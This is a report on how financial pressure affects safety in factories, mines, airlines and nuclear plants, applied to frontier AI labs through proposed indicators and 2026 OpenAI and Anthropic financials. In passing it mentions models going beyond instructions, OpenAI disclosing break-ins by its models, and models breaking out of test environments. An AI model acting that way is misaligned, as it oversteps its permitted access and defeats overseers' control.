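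Still, a link between debt and injuries doesn't prove that one causes the other. Heavy machinery, for instance, injures people and makes good collateral, so firms that own a lot of it can borrow more. To approximate an experiment that gives money to firms at random, Cohn and Wardlaw looked for events that gave firms cash or took it away for reasons unrelated to safety. They compared the change in injuries at affected workplaces with the change at similar, unaffected workplaces. The table gives the results for a change in yearly cash flow worth about 15% of a firm's assets, again one standard deviation.

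| Event | Which workplaces it affected | Implied effect on injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2004 tax holiday on profits that firms brought home from abroad (5.25% instead of 35%) | Those of firms with foreign profits, which gained cash | 8.7% fewer | Not statistically significant in one version that compares workplaces within the same industry |
| The credit crunch of 2007–08 | Those of firms with a lot of debt due in 2008, which lost cash | 11.9% more | Injuries at affected workplaces were already following a different trend |
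| Swings in the oil price, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces belonging to oil producers, which gained cash when the price rose | 8.4% fewer | Only 19 oil-producing firms |

None of these tests would persuade a sceptic by itself, and each relies on an estimate of how much cash the event moved. But the events were largely unrelated and mostly affected different firms. A hidden factor might explain the tax result or the oil result, but it would be an odd coincidence if three separate hidden factors all pushed injuries in the same direction.

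One earlier study found the opposite, that firms with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that it had a small sample and counted violations that inspectors recorded rather than injuries. A firm that is short of money may cut the safety spending that inspectors don't check. This explanation is convenient for them but plausible, and it resembles the worry that a struggling lab would start with cuts that outsiders wouldn't notice.

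The same pattern appears when the people at risk are customers. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that firms with more debt, or a higher chance of failing, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. To test whether the link was causal, they also used outside shocks, including two that cut cash flow across whole industries. Recalls are an imperfect measure of danger because they happen only if someone discovers the defect and the firm acts on it. A firm short of cash may put off an expensive recall, so the true link could be stronger than the recorded one.

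Lenders can add to the pressure. Loan contracts usually contain covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a certain multiple of earnings. If a firm breaks a covenant, its lenders gain a say in how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplaces then become less safe as lenders push for lower costs, although researchers have generally treated lenders' influence as good for the firm. A breach is at least easy to recognise because it is a specific event with a date.

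### Mines in a boom

Economists have known for years that workplace injuries rise in economic booms, when most firms have money to spend. A shortage of money therefore does not fully explain why workplaces become less safe.

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2022) explains much of this puzzle with data on US metal mines. It compares three decades of quarterly prices for 16 metals with each mine's injuries and inspection results. World markets set metal prices, and no single mine's safety record affects them, so a price rise makes a mine richer for reasons unrelated to how well its managers run it.

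When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, its injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15%. If that held for larger changes, a doubling of the price would mean about 11% more injuries. Inspectors also found 0.13% more safety violations for each 1% rise in price, including more that they attributed to negligence or wilful acts. The mines hired more people and had them work longer hours, but neither the longer hours nor the new workers' inexperience fully explained the extra injuries.

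Their explanation fits in one equation. Accidents (A) depend on how much the mine produces (q), how much safety training it gives (T) and how good its equipment is (E). When the price of the metal (p) rises, the change in accidents is:

dA/dp = (∂A/∂q + ∂A/∂T × dT/dq) × dq/dp + ∂A/∂E × dE/dp

A higher price makes the mine produce more. Faster production causes accidents directly and also takes time away from training, so everything in the brackets increases accidents. The last term reduces them, because a richer mine can afford better equipment. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger, but in these mines it was the effect of extra production.

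The paper then separated the effect of cash from the effect of metal prices. Many mines have a sister mine that has the same parent company but produces a different metal. When the sister's metal becomes more valuable, the parent has more cash to share out, but an hour of lost production at the first mine costs no more than before. Injuries at the first mine fell when this happened. More cash made mines safer, as it had made factories safer, while higher prices for their own metal made them more dangerous.

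### Just meeting the forecast

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied the pressure to meet earnings forecasts, which has little to do with how much money a firm has. Analysts at banks and brokers publish forecasts of what each large listed company will earn, and investors can react badly to even a tiny miss. When eBay fell one cent short of the forecast for the last quarter of 2004, its share price dropped 22%, according to Caskey and Ozel's summary of their research, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

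They compared firms that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share with firms that missed it or beat it by more. Firms that barely meet a forecast are more likely than others to have strained to do so. Injury rates were about 12% higher at the firms that met or narrowly beat the forecast. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* puts the range of estimates at 5% to 15%, based on more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 firms between 2002 and 2011. In the raw figures, about one worker in 24 had a reportable injury at these firms, compared with one in 27 at the others.

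Among the firms that just met their forecasts, injuries were higher where output per worker had gone up and where discretionary spending had gone down. Caskey and Ozel had to use discretionary spending as a proxy for safety spending because companies don't report safety spending separately, but include it in a much larger total for overheads.

A shortage of money can't easily explain the pattern. The comparison group included firms that had missed their forecasts badly, and at least some of those must have been in worse financial shape than the firms that just met theirs. The pressure comes from having a public target, and a company has one only because it reports publicly. A private company may have demanding owners, but analysts don't normally publish quarterly forecasts for it, and it has no share price that could fall by a fifth overnight. Requiring labs to publish quarterly results could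 therefore add to the pressure that the rule was meant to reveal.

Some later work supports this. UCLA Anderson Review describes research from 2020 which found that workplaces became safer in the two years after private-equity firms bought listed companies and took them private. Safety improved even though these buyouts usually leave a company with more debt, which on Cohn and Wardlaw's evidence should have made it worse. But the new owners generally plan to sell the company again, which gives them a reason to improve its safety record, so the end of quarterly forecasts may not be the only cause. A 2022 study found that American firms released 15% more toxic material when they were close to their forecasts.

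Airlines show a similar pattern. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports that Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, the chance of an accident was 7% lower. This is hard to reconcile with Rose's figures, which imply that a terrible year should be the most dangerous. The difference may arise because the two studies cover different sets of airlines and have no years in common. An airline that has hopelessly missed its profit goal may also have no more reason to cut corners to reach it.

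The forecast study gives weaker evidence of cause and effect than the work on mines, because no outside event pushed firms towards their forecasts. Its method of grouping firms is also rough, since a firm that overworked its staff and still missed its forecast by a cent counts as being under less pressure. That probably makes the measured difference too small.

Caskey and Ozel's most useful results for a regulator may be those showing when the link between earnings pressure and injuries weakens. Among firms that just met their forecasts, injury rates were more than 6% lower in workplaces with a strong union presence and 4.8% lower in states where injuries raise a firm's insurance costs more. The link was also weaker at firms with a lot of government contracts, which they can lose over a bad safety record. Managers seem to trade safety for earnings less when accidents have consequences the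 firm notices.

### Nuclear plants after deregulation

In the American nuclear power industry, stronger profit incentives did no visible harm to safety. Until the late 1990s, most reactors belonged to price-regulated utilities that could pass many of their costs on to customers. Companies that sold electricity in competitive markets then took over about half the reactors. Critics feared the new owners would neglect safety to make money.

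In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared these reactors with the ones that stayed with regulated utilities and found that safety improved after the change. An earlier version, in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (Hausman 2013), estimated that emergency shutdowns and other unplanned changes in power fell by 17%, fires by 46% and serious enforcement actions by 35%. These estimates are imprecise, but they rule out a moderate increase in any of the three.

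The likely reason is that a reactor costs so much to build and so little to run that its owner loses a lot of money whenever it stops. Under the old system, customers might have paid for replacement electricity, but the new owners had to bear the loss. That gave them good reason to prevent the faults that shut a reactor down, many of which are also dangerous.

A replication has since weakened the finding. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected several problems with the data and methods in this kind of research and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. It now seems doubtful that the sales made reactors safer, but neither Hausman nor Lei and Tsai found that the sales made reactors more dangerous.

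This was not a test of financial trouble, since the new owners weren't generally short of money. They also worked under unusually close supervision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors permanently at the plants and can order owners to shut an unsafe reactor. The industry set up its own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when operators realised that one disaster could shut down the whole industry. Hausman acknowledges that the risk of a catastrophe, which matters most, can't be observed directly, so she had to rely on smaller events that might lead to one.

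### How much of this applies to AI labs?

The effect probably runs in the same direction at AI labs. Safety work there is easy to cut, as it is in a factory, because it costs money now and its benefits are uncertain, slow to arrive and hard to show to investors. The effect held across businesses as different as airlines, factories and mines, where more money tended to mean fewer accidents when nothing else changed.

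Frontier labs, though, spend heavily because they are growing, so most of them look more like a mine whose metal has doubled in price than like an indebted factory. The mining results suggest that it matters where a lab's money comes from. Money from investors should make safety easier to afford, as a sister mine's profits did. Soaring sales also bring in money, but they mean that each week of delay loses more revenue. A dollar from either source adds the same amount to the cash on a lab's balance sheet. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it had plenty of money from both, so its case fits the mining pattern but doesn't prove much. Investors also normally expect growth in return, so their money isn't a pure cash gift.

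The pressure to meet analysts' forecasts should also carry over to AI labs, but only to listed ones. Analysts can now set a public target for Anthropic every quarter, while OpenAI will not face that until it lists.

The size of the effect in other industries doesn't carry over to AI labs, and nobody is likely to measure it there soon. Suppose labs spend half their time under financial strain and that strain makes safety incidents 10% more common. A researcher would need about 3,500 incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, even if the incidents were independent of one another. If strain doubled the rate, about 75 would be enough. Frontier labs have probably disclosed fewer than 75 serious incidents that can be fairly compared.

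Labs' safety records are hard to compare because AI has no agreed measure of harm. American employers must record any injury that needs more than first aid. No similar rule defines a rushed safety test or a model that went beyond its instructions, and labs have a good deal of choice about what to disclose. The difficulty Rose had with airline incidents would therefore be worse for AI. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed break-ins by its models and pauses in its training, so a simple count of incidents would make it look more dangerous than a lab that had disclosed nothing.

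Most of the evidence also concerns ordinary injuries such as sprains and cuts, while the failures that worry AI regulators are rare and severe. A low injury rate doesn't always mean a low risk of disaster. After the Texas City explosion, an independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for a sign that its refineries were safe. The rate of minor incidents at an AI lab could mislead regulators in the same way. Events like the emergency shutdowns Hausman counted are probably a better guide, and the closest equivalent in AI is a model breaking out of its test environment.

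There is reason to expect a stronger link at AI labs than in these industries. An injured worker costs the firm money through insurance, lost production and higher wages for dangerous jobs. Cohn and Wardlaw put the total at roughly $99,000 per injury, though they warn that this rests on many assumptions. But if someone used a model to make a biological weapon, nearly all the harm would fall on people who had no dealings with the lab. Also, no inspectorate watches labs as closely as the NRC watches reactors. On the other hand, the leading labs have raised enormous sums, and easy access to money is one possible reason the largest airlines showed no effect. The weaker inspection seems to matter more than the easy funding, because investors can lose enthusiasm within a few months.

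None of the studies gives a threshold at which regulators should worry. They estimate average effects across many firms, and their measures fit AI labs badly. Debt relative to assets was the most reliable warning sign in factories, but labs have raised much of their money by selling shares, and many of their largest obligations are compute commitments. The obvious measure for a lab that is losing money is runway, or how long its cash will last. But cash balances stopped predicting injuries once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. The timescales also differ, since higher debt in a factory was associated with more injuries for at least two years, and a lab may release several models in that time.

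Even when researchers needed a cutoff, they had little to base it on. In the credit-crunch test, Cohn and Wardlaw counted a firm as exposed if its debt due within a year was at least about 3% of its assets, a cutoff they described as arbitrary. They were able to try other cutoffs on thousands of workplaces, and the result held. A regulator who inspected any lab with less than 12 months of runway would have only a handful of labs on which to test that cutoff.

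## Which figures would show the pressure?

Debt relative to assets was the clearest warning sign in factories, but it would have given no warning at OpenAI in June 2026. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had no debt and had spent only $46 million in a quarter on equipment and other capital goods. OpenAI mostly buys computing power from other companies instead of owning data centres, and a promise to buy more in future years normally stays off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers. A regulator would need other measures for a company like this, and six are worth considering.

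| Indicator | Formula | Where a listed company reports it | Pressure it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | Cash ÷ average monthly net cash outflow | Balance sheet and cash-flow statement | Financial strain now |
| Commitment coverage | Contracted future revenue ÷ fixed future payments, for the same years | Notes on revenue, purchase contracts and leases | Financial strain in later years |
| Dependence | Largest customer's share of revenue, supplier's share of costs or investor's share of funding | Notes on major customers and related parties, ownership table | One outside company's hold over the lab |
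| Conditional funding | Money that depends on unmet conditions ÷ all money promised | Management's discussion, attached contracts | Deadlines and conditions |
| Executive pay | Pay that depends on growth ÷ pay that depends on safety | Prospectus, proxy statement | Shares and bonuses |
| Safety share | Safety staff or computing ÷ all research staff or computing | No required place | Any pressure that leads to cuts in safety work |

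### Runway

OpenAI made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $4.5 billion a month. In December it was still trying to complete a $20 billion funding round. That round would equal about 4.4 months of operating losses at the third-quarter rate, which is not the same as OpenAI's runway.

*OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) attributes the $13.5 billion loss figure to George Hammond of the *Financial Times*. The figure matches documents that the *Wall Street Journal* had seen in November, which gave an "adjusted" operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The adjustment left out $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*), and adding it back gives $13.5 billion. Both newspapers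 may have relied on what OpenAI told its investors, so the match doesn't mean that anyone outside the company has checked the figure.

An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue, whether or not any cash has changed hands. Shares given to employees are a cost to the other shareholders, but they don't use up cash. Excluding those shares, the loss was $3.6 billion a month, and $20 billion would cover five and a half months. Other items, such as a deposit on next year's computing, use up cash now and become a cost later.

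The net loss is an even worse guide. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the *Financial Times* verified. The operating loss for 2025 was $20.9 billion, but the net loss was $60.4 billion, of which $38.5 billion was attributable to OpenAI itself. The net loss was larger because it included a $41.6 billion loss from changes in the value of convertible interests and warrants (rights that can turn into shares), which used no cash. Smaller items, such as interest income, offset a little of this loss.

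Runway needs the cash that actually left the company:

runway in months = (cash + short-term investments − cash the lab may not spend) ÷ monthly (cash used in operations + capital spending)

The best available figure for the outflow is the $45 billion that OpenAI expects to burn in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), which cites people familiar with the company's finances. OpenAI used only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, according to Ehsan's *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned* (2026). To reach $45 billion, it would have to use about $41 billion in the other nine months, or $4.6 billion a month. That is very close to the monthly operating loss, so non-cash costs make little difference here.

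The 4.4-month figure is misleading because it leaves out the cash OpenAI already had. Ehsan puts this at more than $100 billion but doesn't name a source. At $4.6 billion a month, $100 billion would last about 22 months.

A rough check suggests that the $100 billion is plausible but far from certain. OpenAI ended 2025 with about $25 billion in cash, by Zitron's figures. It then raised $122 billion, and a further $11 billion by early November, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). It would have used about $40 billion by the end of November. That leaves $118 billion if investors had paid everything they promised. But $35 billion of Amazon's investment depended on conditions, and without it OpenAI would have about $83 billion, enough for 18 months.

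A regulator would need two documents to settle the matter: OpenAI's balance sheet and its cash-flow statement, which separates money received from money promised. The draft prospectus at the SEC should contain both, but they probably only cover the period up to March, before most of the year's spending.

Either estimate fits OpenAI's decision in September to shelve a nearly finished model, since a company with enough cash for a year and a half can wait a few months.

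Runway can also change quickly. In February OpenAI expected to use $25 billion in 2026. At that rate $100 billion would last four years, but at $45 billion a year it lasts 27 months. Ehsan attributes the overspending to infrastructure, a custom chip called Jalapeno, a planned consumer device and tougher competition. OpenAI could presumably drop the device if money ran short, so a short runway doesn't always force a lab to choose between safety and bankruptcy. A lab can also make its runway look longer by paying suppliers a few weeks late, so a regulator should ask for average cash over the quarter as well as the quarter-end balance.

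### Commitment coverage

Runway based on recent spending leaves out payments that a company has committed to but not yet made. Ehsan reports that OpenAI has roughly $750 billion of compute commitments through 2030, again without a source. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, gives two other totals, both from what OpenAI told investors. All three figures may be right, because a spending plan can include computing that a company hopes to buy but hasn't ordered. A regulator would want only the signed contracts, with the amount due each year and the cost of cancelling.

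It also matters when the payments fall due. OpenAI expects revenue of about $105 billion and a net cash outflow of $40 billion in 2027, so it plans to spend about $145 billion in total that year. Even if all of that went on computing, at least $605 billion of the $750 billion would be left for 2028 to 2030, or more than $200 billion a year. These numbers come from separate leaks and may not fit together. If they do, the heaviest payments would start at about the time OpenAI's present cash ran out.

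Commitment coverage compares such payments with the revenue that customers have already contracted to pay:

coverage = contracted revenue for a period ÷ fixed payments due in the same period

Coverage of 0.2 means that signed contracts would pay for a fifth of the lab's fixed bills, and new sales or investors must cover the rest. Listed companies report contracted revenue as "remaining performance obligations". Their fixed payments are harder to add up because the SEC stopped requiring a table of contractual obligations by due date in 2020, so a reader may have to combine several notes to the financial statements.

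Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate its coverage, and annualized revenue can't replace the missing number. OpenAI told investors that it ended September with about $50 billion of annualized revenue. According to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), the company calculates such figures by adding active subscriptions to projected customer usage, but customers who pay by use can stop at any time. Ehsan adds that some existing investors had doubts about nonbinding spending commitments. It is unclear whether customers had made these to OpenAI or OpenAI had made them to suppliers, but because they are nonbinding, they don't belong in either half of the ratio.

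Low coverage isn't always a bad sign. 金融界 reports that ChatGPT has nearly 100 million paying users. Many pay by the month, so they add almost nothing to contracted revenue, and accounting rules also let companies omit contracts of a year or less from that figure. But these users are unlikely to leave all at once. A lab with mostly consumer sales could therefore have lower coverage than one with a few large business contracts and still be safer. A regulator would learn more from a fall in one lab's coverage than from a comparison between labs.

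Regulators can't rely on suppliers' reports for the missing figures. In January Microsoft told investors what share of its backlog came from OpenAI. The backlog has since grown to $677 billion, and Ehsan notes that Microsoft has not disclosed OpenAI's share of that total.

### Dependence on a few companies

A lab that relies on one company for most of its computing, sales or funding may find it hard to refuse that company anything. The simplest measure of this dependence is the largest partner's share of each total. By Zitron's figures, Microsoft accounted for $17.2 billion of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025, or 51%. Microsoft also owned about a quarter of OpenAI. There is no evidence that it used this position to hurry a model, but such a supplier could offer easier payment terms in return for earlier access.

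OpenAI's known dependence on related customers was much smaller. In 2025, SoftBank provided $867 million, or 6.6% of OpenAI's revenue, and Microsoft provided $303 million, or 2.3%. American companies must disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of revenue, so that rule would not have covered either payment. Both would probably appear among the related-party deals, because SoftBank and Microsoft are large shareholders.

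These shares are easy to misread. When a cloud company resells a lab's models, one customer in the accounts may represent thousands of businesses. The same arrangement could also produce different percentages at two labs. Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, according to Dina.

A lab can reduce its dependence on one cloud supplier by signing long contracts with three more, but that adds to its fixed payments. Dependence on a demanding customer may improve safety, since research found a weaker link between earnings forecasts and injuries at firms with a lot of government contracts to lose.

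### Funding conditions and deadlines

Regulators could easily calculate from the contracts what share of the promised money depends on unmet conditions. That share was half for SoftBank's 2025 investment in OpenAI and 70% for Amazon's in 2026. The deadline for meeting the conditions matters as much as the share. A lab with 18 months of cash can survive missing a six-month deadline, but if it has only four months of cash, the investor in effect sets its timetable.

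OpenAI's latest funding round shows that terms can worsen without any formal condition. In September the company sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. EconoTimes reports that investors offered less than OpenAI had hoped, so it cut the target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had secured $11 billion by early November and then gave investors more time. SoftBank, Sequoia and several other well-known investors were still expected to take part, according to Ehsan.

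OpenAI still has $9 billion to raise, so it has some reason to impress investors with a strong new model. But by the cash estimates above, that money would fund the company for only about two more months, so failing to raise it would embarrass OpenAI more than threaten its survival.

Borrowing may bring stricter terms. Dina reports that OpenAI plans to use debt markets to fund its growth and that it has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. If OpenAI accepts loan covenants, a regulator should ask how close it is to breaching them, given what happened to workplace safety after breaches elsewhere.

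A lab would find it hard to hide a written condition, because the investor has a copy of the contract. Disclosure would be more likely to miss unwritten expectations, such as an investor letting a lab know that it expects a launch by spring. A regulator would also need the full contracts, because listed companies can black out some terms in the versions they publish.

### Executive pay

A US-listed company must describe how it pays its chief executive, its finance chief and the next three highest-paid executives. A regulator could divide the pay that depends on growth, such as sales or the share price, by the pay that depends on safety. The calculation has to include gains on the shares executives own. If an executive has a $1 million bonus, 20% of which depends on safety and the rest on sales, growth seems to count four times as much as safety. But if the same executive owns $100 million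 of shares, a launch that raises the price by 5% is worth another $5 million, and the ratio becomes 29 to 1.

Safety bonuses also depend on how a company defines safety. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the oil rig whose explosion in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. In its proxy statement the following year, Transocean called 2010 its best year ever for safety, and paid executives part of their safety bonuses. The bonus formula used the rate of incidents and their potential severity, and the company had done well on the rate. An AI lab could similarly reward executives for completing every planned test, even if the tests were rushed.

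Companies can keep the target levels for executive bonuses secret if publishing them would help competitors. A regulator can therefore learn from the public documents that revenue affects an executive's pay, but perhaps not that the bonus requires, for example, $30 billion of sales by December.

### Safety spending

A regulator would probably most like to know how much of a lab's effort goes into safety, but company accounts reveal almost nothing about it. Zitron's figures put all of OpenAI's 2025 research and development on a single line of $19.18 billion. No accounting standard defines safety spending, though American standards do define research and development. A new rule will make listed companies break down their main expense lines in annual reports for 2027, but by type of cost, such as pay and depreciation, so the reports won't show what employees were working on.

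Even a willing accountant would struggle to separate safety research from capability research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety researchers did much of the early work on this method, which later helped turn a raw language model into ChatGPT, a product people wanted to use. Teaching an agent to stay within its permissions similarly protects the public and makes the agent easier to sell. A lab could honestly classify either project as safety research or capability research.

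If the ratio were public, labs would have a reason to label more of their work as safety. A lab with 1,000 researchers, 50 of whom work on safety, could raise its safety share from 5% to 15% by moving 100 people who train models to follow instructions into a renamed safety department, without changing anyone's work. At OpenAI, relabelling a twentieth of the 2025 research budget would have added nearly $1 billion to its reported safety spending.

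Companies do respond to ratios this way. China gave a lower tax rate to firms whose research spending passed a set percentage of sales. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimated that other expenses relabelled as research made up 24.2% of the research spending that firms reported, even though Chinese tax officials had a definition of research to enforce.

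Labs have published a few figures, but they measure very different things. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be provided over four years. Because the amount was fixed at that date, it became a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. After a tenfold increase, it would be only 2% of the total. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, just after OpenAI had disbanded the team, that the team had never received its promised share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. It was also unclear whether the promise meant 20% each year or 5% each year.

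OpenAI's 2026 figure for monitoring its models is also roughly 20%, but it is unrelated to the earlier promise and covers only the training and tests that OpenAI monitors. Anthropic's figure of 5–10% of employees was a forecast for a single security standard. It covers people who protect models and company systems from theft, some of whom any large software company would need.

A falling share can also mean that safeguards have become more efficient. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a set of filters against questions about dangerous weapons added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model. About a year later, a redesigned version added roughly 1%. A regulator who looked only at spending would have mistaken this improvement for a severe cut.

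Narrower measures would work better. A regulator could ask how many days passed between the final version of a model and its release, or how many hours of computing the lab spent on testing it. The single week of testing for GPT-4o would have stood out. The regulator could also ask what fraction of the safety teams' computing requests the lab granted, which would have exposed the Superalignment problem within months. Staff might learn to ask for less, so someone would also need to interview them. The definitions would have to stay fixed for several years, and each lab's figures would be comparable mainly with its own earlier ones.

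### Ranking the indicators

The ranking below gives equal weight to how much a regulator could learn from each figure and how hard that figure is to manipulate. It is a judgement, since nobody has tested these indicators on AI labs.

| Rank | Indicator | What a regulator could learn | Difficulty of gaming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Funding conditions and deadlines | A lot, if a contract names an event and a date | High for written terms |
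| 2 | Commitment coverage, year by year | A lot about strain that is still years away | Medium |
| 3 | Runway | Whether the lab can afford a delay now | High if an auditor checks the cash |
| 4 | Executive pay | Whom a launch would enrich, and roughly by how much | Medium |
| 5 | Dependence | Who has influence, but not how they use it | Medium |
| 6 | Safety share of research | Very little without a fixed definition | Low |

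Funding terms come first because they can connect money to a particular decision. A regulator who sees a contract that pays out only if a model ships by June knows which safety tests to watch and when. Many labs may have no such clause, in which case the payment schedule is the most useful document. For OpenAI, the schedule would reveal more than runway would, because according to the leaked figures the company has plenty of cash today and very large bills later. Runway is harder to fake, since an auditor can confirm the cash balance with the bank, but it gives a clear warning only when a lab is already close to trouble.

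The safety share would rank first if anyone could measure it well, because it is the only indicator on the list that measures safety work directly. At present, a lab could double its reported share by renaming a department, without doing any more safety work.

None of the six figures measures competitive pressure well, and Anthropic could have had a comfortable runway in the month it dropped its promise to pause. Prices may be a better sign of that pressure. According to Dina, OpenAI's revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter, helped by what Bloomberg called aggressive price cuts. A price cut can also mean that a model has become cheaper to run, so a regulator would need the lab's costs to tell the difference. But labs post the prices they charge software developers on their websites, so a regulator can follow those without a new disclosure law.

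## What did the first frontier-lab prospectuses reveal?

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it three times before its shares began trading. Outsiders could use it to work out most of the six indicators for a leading American lab, and investors can sue if it misleads them. The figures show that Anthropic has far more cash than it needs for the next year or two, but can pay its computing bills after that only if it keeps growing.

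### What outsiders had already worked out

Several firms tried to reconstruct the prospectus before it came out, and their revenue estimates were close. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which drew on company announcements and press reports, put first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion, and the actual figure was $4.7 billion. Leaks were also fairly accurate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, and Anthropic later reported $17.0 billion. Bloomberg's figure for adjusted operating margin was further off, at 11% compared with the 15% Anthropic reported.

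Outsiders knew much less about what Anthropic owed and who controlled it. In September, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* added up the compute commitments Anthropic had announced and got a little over $180 billion. PitchBook (2026) listed founder control and the future of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints directors, as unknowns that the prospectus would resolve. On 7 October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) could still only presume that shareholders could somehow dissolve the trust, because the trust agreement was secret.

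| Subject | Before the prospectus | After it |
|---|---|---|
| First-quarter revenue | $4.8 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Compute commitments | More than $180 billion announced | $900.9 billion, including leases and supporting infrastructure |
| Founders' votes | Unknown | 50.1% on general matters |
| Trust agreement | Secret | Published as an exhibit |

Some of this reached the press early. In late September, *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) described a leaked draft. But a regulator who relied on press reports for most of 2026 would have known Anthropic's sales to within a few per cent and missed most of its future bills.

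### Sales, losses and cash

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about 14 times the figure a year earlier. The original prospectus covered results through the end of June. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, compares with the earlier results. Subtracting the second-quarter figures from the half-year totals gives the first-quarter figures.

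| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% | Profit of $1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% | Loss of $0.6 billion |

Anthropic was making an operating loss of about $560 million a month in the first quarter, when it dropped its promise to pause, but the $30 billion it had just raised would have covered losses at that rate for more than four years. The prospectus therefore supports the view that Anthropic was responding to its rivals and not to a shortage of money. It appeared eight months after the decision, too late to serve as a warning.

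The net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion. Most of it came from a rise in the value of convertible notes, much as most of OpenAI's 2025 net loss came from a rise in the value of securities that can turn into shares. Mowshowitz points out that the notes had in effect already become shares, and that the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year. Runway, the time until a company runs out of cash, doesn't apply when it takes in more cash than it spends.

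Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts Anthropic's liquidity at the end of September at $146.6 billion, including an unused credit line. According to Anthropic (2026), the IPO then raised $93.5 billion from 1.127 billion shares, more than the $81.3 billion in the headlines, because the banks running the sale took up their full option on extra shares. All but about $2 billion of that went to the company, before fees. Anthropic also completed a private share sale. If that sale raised the planned $26 billion, the company had roughly $264 billion available, less whatever it had spent since September.

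Computing was by far the largest cost. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in the first half on computing and infrastructure for research, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) puts compute and infrastructure expenses at $8.945 billion for the same six months. The two totals probably come from different lines of the accounts, and either one is more than half of revenue. Anthropic's statement that it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure is harder to explain. Kahn's figures give about $1.35 for the half-year, so the company must define computing costs more narrowly or use another period, and a regulator would want to know which.

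Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs far more than computing under its long-term contracts. It also recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The same amendment provides a rare measure of competitive pressure. Between the second and third quarters, price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, or 3.5% of the quarter's sales. That is noticeable but hardly a sign of desperate price-cutting. Some of it reflects ordinary bulk discounts, and newer models may be cheaper to run. The figure would be more useful if it were reported every quarter, because a jump from 3.5% to 15% in one quarter would be hard to explain without a price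 war.

None of these quarterly figures had been fully audited. The accounts for the nine months to September, which cover most of the revenue Anthropic has ever earned, are unaudited.

### $900 billion of promises

The press printed at least five totals for Anthropic's commitments within three weeks, and most of the differences come from what each one counts.

| Total | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
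| At least $389.9 billion | 26 October | Cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX |
| At least $475 billion | 26 October | Cloud computing from all the main suppliers |
| Up to $750 billion | 26 October | The above plus leases of computing chips |
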